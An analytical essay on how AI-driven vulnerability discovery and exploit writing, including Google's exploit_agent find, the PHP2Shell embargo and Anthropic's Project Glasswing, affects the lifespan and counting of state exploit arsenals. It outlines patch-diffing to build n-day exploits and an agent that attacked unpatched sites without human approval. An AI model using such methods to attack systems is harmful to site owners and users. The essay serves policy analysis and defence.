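A patch draws attention to a flaw and also shows attackers where it is. When the company behind Ledgerbox fixes its program, anyone can compare the new version with the old one. Most of the code is identical, but the printing feature now has a few extra lines that check a password. An attacker who knew nothing about the flaw the day before now knows to attack the printing feature, because the old version lacks that check.

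In real software, the changed lines are often harder to interpret, and one update may mix security fixes with hundreds of unrelated changes. Attackers once needed skilled people for this work but now give much of it to AI. Google's researchers think AI is better suited to finding n-days than zero-days, because it only has to read the two versions and the maker's notes, not search a whole program.

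In September 2026 Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, as Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported. By mid-November it had found one, which it calls exploit_agent, on a server that the operator had left open to the internet. The system ran day and night and used several language models to do four things:

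1. It compared popular web applications before and after their makers announced patches.
2. It worked out which flaw each patch had fixed.
3. It wrote an exploit for that flaw.
4. It launched the exploit against sites that hadn't updated, without asking a person for approval.

The server also held stolen data and scripts for use after a break-in, including one that removed back doors left by rival hackers. Records suggested the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, comments in Russian suggest that a Russian speaker wrote or ran the system. Google hasn't named a culprit.

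It is unclear how well exploit_agent worked. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that it was the first case her team had found in which AI automated the whole process, up to gaining access to organisations. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gives no number of victims and doesn't show that any exploit the system wrote led to the stolen data. NDTV also points out that Google sells protection against such attacks. Google's short announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, moves directly from describing the threat to presenting the company's products.

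Google says these systems make a lot of noise, leave recognisable traces in their code and sometimes attack targets that don't exist. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated versions within three to six months. This implies that Google doesn't consider the one it found very sophisticated.

An earlier attack is better evidence of speed, although people played a larger part in it. In late August 2026, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, which offices use to manage printers. Security researchers using AI had working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. The security company GreyNoise then tracked an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace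 to the first break-in in just under four hours, and later compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, said that most attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). The use of zero-days has grown more slowly. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in use in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the 100 of 2023. The average was 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026, but August had 22, so the slower growth may not last.

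The PaperCut timing matters more for a state's arsenal than the number of victims does. A state that can write an exploit in an afternoon after each patch doesn't need to store one in advance. The exploit might not exist when the state declares its arsenal, so the state could truthfully leave it out, then write and use it the following week.

### How soon after disclosure an exploit appears

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper about European product-safety law, cites data on 3,549 flaws matched with exploits from ten sources. The data apparently come from a public tracker called the Zero Day Clock. In 2018 the median gap between a flaw's disclosure and an exploit for it was 771 days. By 2021 it had shrunk to 68 days and by 2023 to 5.3, and in 2025 it reached zero.

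Over the same period, the share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%. Once that share passes half, the median can't be above zero, however long the other exploits take. Many of those early exploits were presumably zero-days, whose makers had no patch to learn from, so a median of zero doesn't show that attackers now turn the typical patch into an exploit on the day it comes out.

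The fall from 771 days is probably exaggerated too. Attackers have had more than eight years to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2018, but a flaw disclosed in 2025 hasn't been public for 771 days yet. If the data group flaws by year of disclosure, the recent medians are too short because they don't yet include exploits that take longer to appear. Ablon and Bogart used the Kaplan-Meier method to correct for the same problem. The data also leave out flaws that nobody has exploited.

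Combining ten sources adds further uncertainty, because one may record the first published demonstration and another the first real attack. Public records also often give a date without a time, so a gap of 20 hours can appear as zero or one day. Mayoral-Vilches reports a curve that fits the data closely and reaches a median of one day by 2028. The curve is little use as a forecast, however, because the measured median had already reached zero in 2025.

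The direction of the change is more credible than its size. Google Cloud separately observed that the time between disclosure and active exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. If attackers need days and the median organisation takes 43 days to patch, most targets are still vulnerable when the first attacks begin.

But time to exploit measures only when attacks start. Static Tundra is first known to have used the Smart Install flaw about three years after the patch, and the group was still using it four years later. Anyone holding exploits also needs to know how long enough targets will stay vulnerable.

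### An exploit that expires one target at a time

Suppose an intelligence service has an exploit for 1,000 routers that interest it, and the maker releases a patch today. Attentive owners run 700 of them and each year fix 90% of those still vulnerable. Slower owners run another 200 and fix or replace 30% a year. Nobody maintains the last 100, and only 10% of those go out of service each year.

| Years after the patch | Routers still open | Of these, routers nobody looks after | Chance that at least one of 20 random routers is open |
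|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 300 | 90 | Over 99% |
| 2 | 186 | 81 | 98% |
| 3 | 142 | 73 | 95% |
| 5 | 93 | 59 | 86% |
| 7 | 64 | 48 | 74% |

In this illustration, which uses invented percentages, the exploit loses 70% of its targets in the first year but only about 16% of the remaining ones in the seventh, because by then most of them have no one clearly responsible for maintaining them. With any mixture of careful and careless owners, the number of targets falls fast and then levels off. EternalBlue, which kept working long after the patch came out, follows the same pattern.

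When this exploit expired depends on how expiry is defined and what the attacker was targeting. Under RAND's rules, it expired no later than the day of the patch. It lost half its targets in just under six months. A service that wanted to get into one particular router with an attentive owner would probably have lost its chance within the year. But a service that wanted to get into a telecoms company, and could use any of 20 routers, would still have had about a three in four chance after seven years.

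An arsenal therefore has no single expiry date, even if every flaw in it becomes public on the same day. This also makes a "working" exploit harder to define. If "working" means working against the intended targets, a state can't justify its count without revealing whom it intends to attack, and the count may fall when a foreign company replaces some routers.

The parties to an agreement could avoid this by counting every exploit that still works on some machine. Each would then have to list thousands of public exploits that the other also has, and the secret ones would make up a small part of the total. They could instead count only exploits for flaws that aren't public, which is closer to what most people mean by a stockpile. Under that rule, Russia and China could both have left the Smart Install exploit out of their declarations while they were using it.

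## PHP2Shell, one flaw found by several teams within weeks

If an agreement counts only exploits for secret flaws, an exploit no longer counts once someone else finds and publishes the flaw it uses. In August 2026 three teams reported closely related flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. Almost every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012, had at least one of them. PHP's developers released a patch on 21 October, 81 days after the first team's discovery.

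When PHP runs out of memory or hits another fatal error while answering a web request, it can leave half-finished or outdated data behind. PHP may later treat this data as valid, which can let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. The official advisory, in PHP's *News Archive* (2026), lists two vulnerabilities of this kind. Researchers call the pair PHP2Shell (a shell is a program that accepts typed commands).

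### From an old warning to three reports

The PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, published a history of the flaw on the day of the patch. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* summarises it. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP, and a developer fixing the problems it found noticed signs of another in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody knew how to attack it, so the developers dealt with clearer problems first. Every proposed fix also had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or forcing outside developers to change their extensions.

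Work on a fix "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months", according to a PHP Foundation post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. In May 2026 it announced a new grant-funded security team (PHP Foundation, 2026).

On 30 July Calif, the company that had bypassed Apple's memory tagging in the spring, began to audit PHP at the Foundation's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that the audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that uses its models to find flaws in open-source software.

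OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* lists the dates the finders gave. On 1 August, Ryan Austin of Calif found several ways to attack PHP. Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, sent a working demonstration three days later and reported the second flaw on 21 August. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found its first flaw on 19 August and reported it on 24 August.

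OpenAI's researchers also reported the cause of the first flaw on 11 August, and the Foundation says they did so independently of Calif. They reported another way to attack it on 18 September. Accounts differ slightly on what Wiz found. The Foundation credits Wiz with another method of attack, while MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports OpenAI as saying that Wiz independently discovered both flaws.

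### How the embargo failed

People who fix a flaw in secret usually agree on an embargo, a time before which nobody may publish anything about the flaw. The PHP2Shell embargo ended at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. Companies that package PHP for other users needed the fix early, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare needed time to write rules to block attacks. OpenAI and its partners also told the White House, CISA and foreign partners. Telling more organisations protected more users but also increased the risk of a leak.

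The embargo broke down in its last two days. The table combines the finders' dates with the times given in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), and shows what a state outside the group could have learned if it had secretly held the same exploit.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event | What an outside holder could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Calif finds ways to attack PHP | Nothing |
| 11 to 24 August | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz send reports to PHP | Nothing |
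| 17 October | Amazon detects attempted attacks | Nothing, unless they reach a system it watches |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online | Someone has found serious flaws |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers announce that the patch will come a day early | The patch is less than 19 hours away |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit | Someone else has a working exploit |
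| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases software containing the fix | Which code the fix changes |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the patch | The full details of the fix |

Chainguard had received the fix in advance so its customers could update at the agreed time. The Foundation criticised the company for releasing the fix early and disregarding weeks of coordination, although Tom's Hardware describes the early release as an accident. Attackers had more than six hours to compare the fixed software with older versions before most owners could get the fix.

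Amazon doesn't know how the attackers behind the 17 October attempts had learned of the flaws, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*. Somebody covered by the embargo may have leaked the details, or the attackers may have found a flaw themselves. If they did find one, there were at least four finders, one of whom never reported anything. The Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, says nobody reported a successful attack before the patch.

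### What a state with the exploit would have seen

A state that had found one of these flaws in 2012 could have kept it secret for 14 years. At the constant death rate implied by RAND's lifetimes, only about one secret exploit in eight lasts that long. The state would have seen no sign that the exploit's last 81 days had begun. The exploit would have passed every weekly test, and the state could truthfully have included it in a declaration on 1 October. The first public warning came 23 hours before the patch.

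There is no evidence that any state held the exploit. Wiz's researchers told Help Net Security (*PHP2Shell*, 2026) that showing the flaws were exploitable was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". The flaws were old, but there may have been no working exploit before August 2026.

A government inside the embargo would have known about the flaw much earlier than its rivals. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a standard procedure that OpenAI has since proposed for such cases. Maintainers would decide who is told early, and each participant would receive what its role requires, in some cases including a working demonstration exploit. A government that received one would temporarily hold an exploit for a secret flaw without having looked for it.

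This complicates the rule that parties declare only exploits for flaws that aren't public. For 71 days after Calif's report, PHP2Shell fell into the group Smeets places between zero-days and n-days, because PHP's developers knew about the flaws but hadn't released a patch. If the rule covered such flaws, a government would have to declare exploits it had received only to protect its own computers, and the declaration might break the embargo. If the rule exempted them, a government could leave out an exploit it had developed for attack as soon as the software's maker learned of the flaw.

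With advance notice, a government that already held the exploit would also learn roughly when it would expire. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, that is a reason to use it before then.

### Millions of attempts and few break-ins

Attackers began trying the exploit on a large scale as soon as the patch came out. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and "millions" by the next day, according to a Guardian report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that parts of Wikipedia, Dutch government services and the Australian government's cybersecurity website, which had carried the official advice on the flaws, also went offline.

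Few of the attempts are known to have succeeded. The first confirmed successes were on decoy servers that the researcher Adel Karimi set up to observe attacks. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) reports that attackers ran commands 35 times across three of them, under conditions that deliberately favoured the attack. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly on Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* describes another campaign that took over 25 servers, apparently linked to the US government.

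One reason for the low number of break-ins is that the exploit doesn't transfer easily from one server to another. An attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP. Many systems also place a program's code at random locations in memory, and TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* says this defence probably stopped many attacks. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* says that adapting the exploit to each target takes considerable skill from a person or an AI model. A state that had held the exploit for years could have prepared for its chosen targets in advance, so the exploit could still have been valuable to a spy despite the small number of break-ins.

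Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* lists official updates only for PHP 8.2 and later. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, PHP's developers published source code fixes that owners or their suppliers have to build into a working version themselves. The developers published nothing for versions 5.4 to 7.3, although some companies supply their own fixes. PHP is also built into devices such as firewalls and storage boxes, and some of these will probably stay unpatched as long as the neglected Cisco routers did.

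It is unclear how many servers run PHP versions without an official fix. Tom's Hardware says that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, but it gives no source. At one point it describes the whole 73% as sites "still stuck with PHP 7", and it wrongly lists PHP 8.1 as supported. Without knowing which versions the 73% includes, readers can't tell how many of those installations had an official fix available.

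The patching figures are uncertain too. Censys, a company that scans the internet, first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable installations out of 119 million, and later about 29 million. Its scans rely on the version number that a server reports. Some suppliers add the fix without changing that number, which makes patched servers look vulnerable. Some owners responded to the news by hiding their version number, which removes their servers from the count whether they are patched or not. By the later count, 62% of PHP servers reported no version, so part of the drop may be due to vulnerable servers that were no longer counted.

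### Whether AI made rediscovery more likely

The three teams' findings are dated 1, 11 and 19 August, a span of 18 days. (11 August is the date of OpenAI's report, since its date of discovery isn't public.) If each finding had been equally likely to fall on any day since PHP 5.4 came out, the chance of all three falling within 18 days would be less than one in 25,000. Either the flaws had become easier to find by the summer of 2026, or several teams had a reason to look in the same place at the same time.

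The finders' accounts support the first explanation. Wiz says AI models allowed one researcher to do in a week what would have taken a large team months. Its researcher Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that the flaw had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". PHP's developers had seen signs of the problem in 2024 without finding a way to exploit it, while Calif had a working exploit about two weeks after starting its audit. But the developers were trying to repair PHP and Calif was trying to attack it, so the comparison exaggerates AI's contribution. OpenAI and Google, which sell the models the finders used, also have a commercial interest in the claim.

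Good evidence supports the second explanation too. Calif was working in OpenAI's programme, and OpenAI's researchers reported the same cause on the same day. Calif and Wiz both used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Teams that use the same model on the same code will probably get some of the same findings, even without communicating.

The security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that a human at Calif decided where to look, building on an earlier bug. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) had already described a different flaw that Calif found with AI that spring, so the company knew the code well. Austin cautions that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

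The teams found the same flaws even though PHP had other serious ones. Less than a month after PHP2Shell, PHP's developers fixed several more critical flaws, some of which they considered as dangerous as PHP2Shell, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. If PHP had ten serious flaws, all equally easy to find, and three teams each found one at random, all three would find the same one only 1% of the time. Real teams can find several flaws each, which makes an overlap more likely, but shared models and shared hints probably explain much of this one.

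Wiz's discovery is the best evidence that AI makes independent rediscovery more likely, since Wiz apparently worked outside OpenAI's programme and gives much of the credit to Google's model. But it is only one case. Herr and colleagues could calculate a rediscovery rate because their records included the flaws that only one party had found. To do the same for AI-assisted teams, researchers would need to know every valid flaw that each team found in PHP and how many of these another team also found. The Foundation's totals don't provide this. Since July it has published 15 vulnerabilities and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, but it doesn't say how many were duplicates.

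In principle, AI could even make it less likely that two searchers find the same flaw. If it turns many old bugs once thought harmless into exploitable flaws, searchers have more to choose from. The risk to any one secret exploit therefore depends on how fast discoveries grow compared with the number of flaws that AI makes exploitable. OpenAI expects findings like PHP2Shell to increase sharply in the coming months. Jake Williams, of the security firm Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that more old bugs would surface but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit".

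A state loses its exploit whether the other finders worked independently or from the same hints, but the difference matters for predicting which exploits it will lose next. If organised audits make most of the new discoveries, the state will mainly lose exploits against widely used open-source software, and it will lose them in groups. A state with several secret exploits against PHP could have lost some in October and others in November, while its exploits against a little-known industrial controller lasted as long as before.

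## Project Glasswing and the race between AI bug finding and patching

Since April 2026 the AI company Anthropic has run a far larger search than Calif's audit of the programming language PHP. In this search, called Project Glasswing, software companies, banks and other organisations use Anthropic's models to look for flaws in their own code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that these partners found at least 129,000 vulnerabilities from April to July, and that Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far.

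These searches may turn up flaws that a state's secret exploits rely on. But an exploit keeps working until someone fixes the flaw and the target installs the fix, and the state can use similar models to find replacements. Whether AI shrinks or enlarges the state's arsenal depends on whether the state loses exploits faster than it replaces them.

The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only 33 organisations. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either number because most of the flaws are in private code.

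### What Mythos Preview did, and at what cost

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the project, on 7 April. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to defenders first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million of free use.

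Anthropic opened the project to about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it merged the project into a wider scheme for vetted security workers. The scheme's least restricted tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government vet its members together. The government therefore has some influence over which foreign organisations can use the models this freely.

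*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model. They put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to check them. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the staff first had the model rate each file by how likely it was to contain a flaw, then gave each copy of the model a different file. A final copy reviewed the reports and dropped the trivial ones.

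The oldest flaw found this way was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It was in code that tracks which data has arrived over a network connection, and it let an outsider crash the machine remotely. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. A crash can disrupt a network but doesn't let a spy read anything, so the flaw would have been of little use for espionage.

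The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. That flaw was the most serious finding, and the search also produced "several dozen" others. If that means between 36 and 60, each finding cost at most about $300 to $600.

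Writing an exploit for a flaw is harder than finding the flaw, and Mythos Preview improved more at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave the model flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already patched. It turned them into working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. These exploits attacked only the part of the browser that runs web-page code, so a real attacker would still have needed a way out of the browser's sandbox.

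### How automated patching works

A discovery doesn't disable anybody's exploit until someone writes a fix, and AI can do part of that work too. A system that repaired the missing password check in Ledgerbox would go through five steps:

1. Find the flaw. The system reads the code and notices that the printing feature hands over files without asking for a password.
2. Reproduce it. The system runs a copy of Ledgerbox on an isolated machine and tries to print a file without logging in. If this fails, it probably drops the report.
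3. Propose a fix. The system writes a few lines of code that ask for the password.
4. Test the fix. The system repeats the attack, which should now fail, and runs the program's ordinary tests to see whether honest users can still print.
5. Review. One of Ledgerbox's programmers reads the change and decides whether to release it.

The first four steps suit automation because the attack either works or fails. Review is harder to automate because a fix can pass every test and still break something nobody wrote a test for. For example, if the ministry's archive prints its records every night without logging in, the new check would stop the printing.

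DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the finalists' systems had to find and patch them without human help. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The organisers used automated tests to judge the patches, so the contest didn't measure how long maintainers would take to accept them.

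Newer systems have produced patches that people released. *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published in May, reported that customers had used Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. According to SecurityBrief US, many Glasswing partners also use the model to draft patches and run checks before they release software.

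These organisations were fixing their own code, so the people who ran the scan could also get the fix approved. In open-source software, an outsider usually sends the report to volunteers who have other work to do.

### Where fixes wait for people

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its own search for vulnerabilities in open-source software. The table compares the totals of 2 November with those from May. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May figures at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

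| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, the number of Anthropic's reports rose by about 3,500 and the number of patches by about 530, or one patch for every six or seven reports. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the reports already waiting, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

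Maintainers don't hear about many of the flaws right away. Six outside security firms check the model's findings for Anthropic. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had gone through this check. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed. Maintainers also received 3,225 reports without the outside check, sometimes because they had asked for all the findings.

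Maintainers are the next bottleneck. They had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, and some had asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Users then have to install the patch, and Anthropic's totals don't cover that delay.

In October Anthropic tried to clear the first queue by sending more findings without human review. Its free service, OSS Scanner, searches the code of open-source projects that sign up and emails the results to their maintainers, with a proposed fix if it has one. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to volunteers. Professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated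 other findings or known problems, and one was wrong.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic's own rate of confirmed findings is 94.2%, but it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Curl may also be an unusually hard test, because many people have already searched it and fewer real flaws are left to report.

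The security company VulnCheck is the project's most persistent critic. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity calls the results "a staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed. The comparison is harsh, since maintainers have never heard of most of those findings. By Anthropic's count, maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws it has reported, which is still low for a project meant to protect critical software. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already found the shortage of patches strange in June, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to explain it (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

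Garrity also noticed that the ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase isn't evidence for his interpretation that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, which fits the suspicion raised by PHP2Shell that searches with the same models turn up the same flaws.

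Anthropic thinks outsiders are rediscovering flaws more often, so it is shortening its disclosure deadlines. For serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, it will publish after 30 days instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It allows longer for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. The deadline applies whether or not a patch is ready, so some flaws will become public while every user is still exposed.

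A state that holds an exploit for a flaw Anthropic has reported gets extra time to use it when the maintainer is slow to patch. The new deadline cuts that extra time by up to 60 days. This loss is small for an exploit that would otherwise last about seven years, but it matters more if AI cuts the typical life to one year.

Secret flaws are also hard to count, even for a holder that wants to disclose them. Anthropic could truthfully say that it had found about 38,000 possible flaws, confirmed about 6,000 or reported about 5,000. Its total of reports was lower in November than in October because many had turned out to be duplicates and it had withdrawn others. A state that declared its exploits would also have to choose what to count, and might have to correct its total even if its arsenal had not changed.

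### How AI makes replacement cheaper

In July 2026 a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber described using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over websites that run WordPress. The flaw was in a feature WordPress introduced in 2020. The exploit worked on WordPress's default settings and required no password. He cites estimates that more than 500 million sites use the software.

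The title of his account, Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), refers to the market price of such an exploit. RCE stands for remote code execution, the ability to run commands on someone else's machine. He puts his own cost at about $25, the share of his monthly subscription that the search used. He had asked the model to search for at least six hours, and after it found a way to read a site's database, it took about four more hours to turn this into full control.

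The $25 is the finder's own figure and covers only the computing for a successful search. It leaves out his experience, the day he spent working out what the model had done, and any failed searches. Even if the real cost were a thousand times higher, it would be a twentieth of what brokers pay. A gap that large should attract more people to the search, which would lower prices and make rediscovery more likely.

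Some people without his experience have done similar work. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. BUSBY, the group in the RAND study, took a median of 22 days to write an exploit after finding a flaw.

In May 2026 Google reported the first case it knew of in which attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. A state that searches for exploits avoids most of the delays that defenders face. It doesn't need a maintainer's approval, and it can stop once it has one reliable way in, whereas defenders have to fix every flaw that an attacker might find.

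Google figures reported by Help Net Security suggest that the discovery of flaws has grown faster than attacks. Publicly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers used an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. They exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, although they may yet exploit some of the recent ones.

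These figures cover only attacks that someone noticed. A state that found twice as many zero-days in 2026 but kept them in reserve would not have changed Google's count.

### What faster discovery does to the size of an arsenal

An arsenal that gains r new exploits a year, with a death rate of λ, settles at r/λ exploits, or r times the mean life in years. At RAND's estimate of 6.9 years, a state needs 14.5 new exploits a year to keep 100. If AI cut the mean life to one year, the state would need 100 a year. Nobody has measured the current mean life, so the one-year figure is only an illustration.

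| Mean life | New exploits a year | Size at which the arsenal settles | Share of a declared list still alive after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 14.5 | 100 | 87% |
| 1 year | 14.5 | 14.5 | 37% |
| 1 year | 50 | 50 | 37% |
| 1 year | 100 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 year | 200 | 200 | 37% |

An arsenal can therefore shrink, stay the same size or double, depending on whether AI speeds up the state's own searches more than everyone else's. Its contents change faster in every case. A list that would have been 87% accurate after a year at the RAND rate would be only 37% accurate. To keep the list at least 87% accurate, the parties would have to report about every 53 days.

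The total would also change more quickly. If the mean life dropped to one year and the state kept adding new exploits at the same rate, its arsenal would fall from 100 exploits to about 46 after a year and 26 after two. A change in the number of exploits added each year would have half its eventual effect on the total in about eight months, compared with almost five years at the old mean life, so a state could rebuild or expand its arsenal between two yearly declarations.

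A state controls how fast it finds exploits, but how long they last depends mostly on what other people find and fix. States with good AI models would find new exploits as they lost old ones, while states without them would lose just as many and find few replacements. AI could therefore widen the gap between arsenals even if it made the average one smaller.

Disclosures have doubled, but some of the additional flaws are in products too new for anyone to hold old exploits against them. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software alone in the first eight months of 2026. The doubling therefore doesn't mean that secret exploits now last half as long, which would have cut their mean life to about three and a half years.

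The large backlog of reports also slows the loss of secret exploits. If maintainers handled reports faster, these exploits would stop working sooner, even if bug finding did not improve. The number of people available to review patches may therefore affect arsenals as much as the next AI model does.

### Whether the flaws will run out

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run, but warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". They compare AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random data to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them to secure important software. Once developers can check new code with AI models before releasing it, attackers should have less to find.

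If the supply of flaws does shrink, states will find fewer new exploits for their arsenals, and any two searchers will be more likely to find the same ones. The exploits that have lasted longest may be at particular risk, because Mythos Preview found many flaws that people had missed for ten or twenty years. In the RAND data, an exploit became safer once it had survived its first year, but that may no longer hold.

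So far, better models have kept finding new flaws in code that earlier models had already searched. Mozilla's 271 flaws were over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A program in which one model finds no flaws may therefore still contain many that a better model would find. Better evidence that the flaws were running out would be if equally capable models found fewer each time they scanned the same code.

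New code also keeps adding to the supply of flaws. OSS Scanner returns to each project to look for recently introduced ones. Unless programmers check new code before they release it, as Carlini and colleagues hope they will, the supply could level off without ever running out.

Another objection is that most of the flaws AI finds are useless to attackers. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also failed to write a working exploit for a flaw it found in software that separates customers' machines in data centres. Garrity has traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of them.

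Two of the 442 flaws were exploited. At Google's rate of one in 431, a random group of that size would contain about one exploited flaw, so there is no sign that attackers avoid Anthropic's discoveries. Google also found that half of the flaws it thought AI had discovered let an attacker run commands remotely, compared with 26% of the others. It attributes much of the difference to research teams, which tend to aim AI tools at sensitive systems. Intelligence agencies would also aim them at such systems.

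An exploit's usefulness also depends on who has it. Hacktron's AI system found a flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure. But a state with time to prepare for one target may find a use for flaws that are difficult to exploit and that criminals ignore, as with PHP2Shell.

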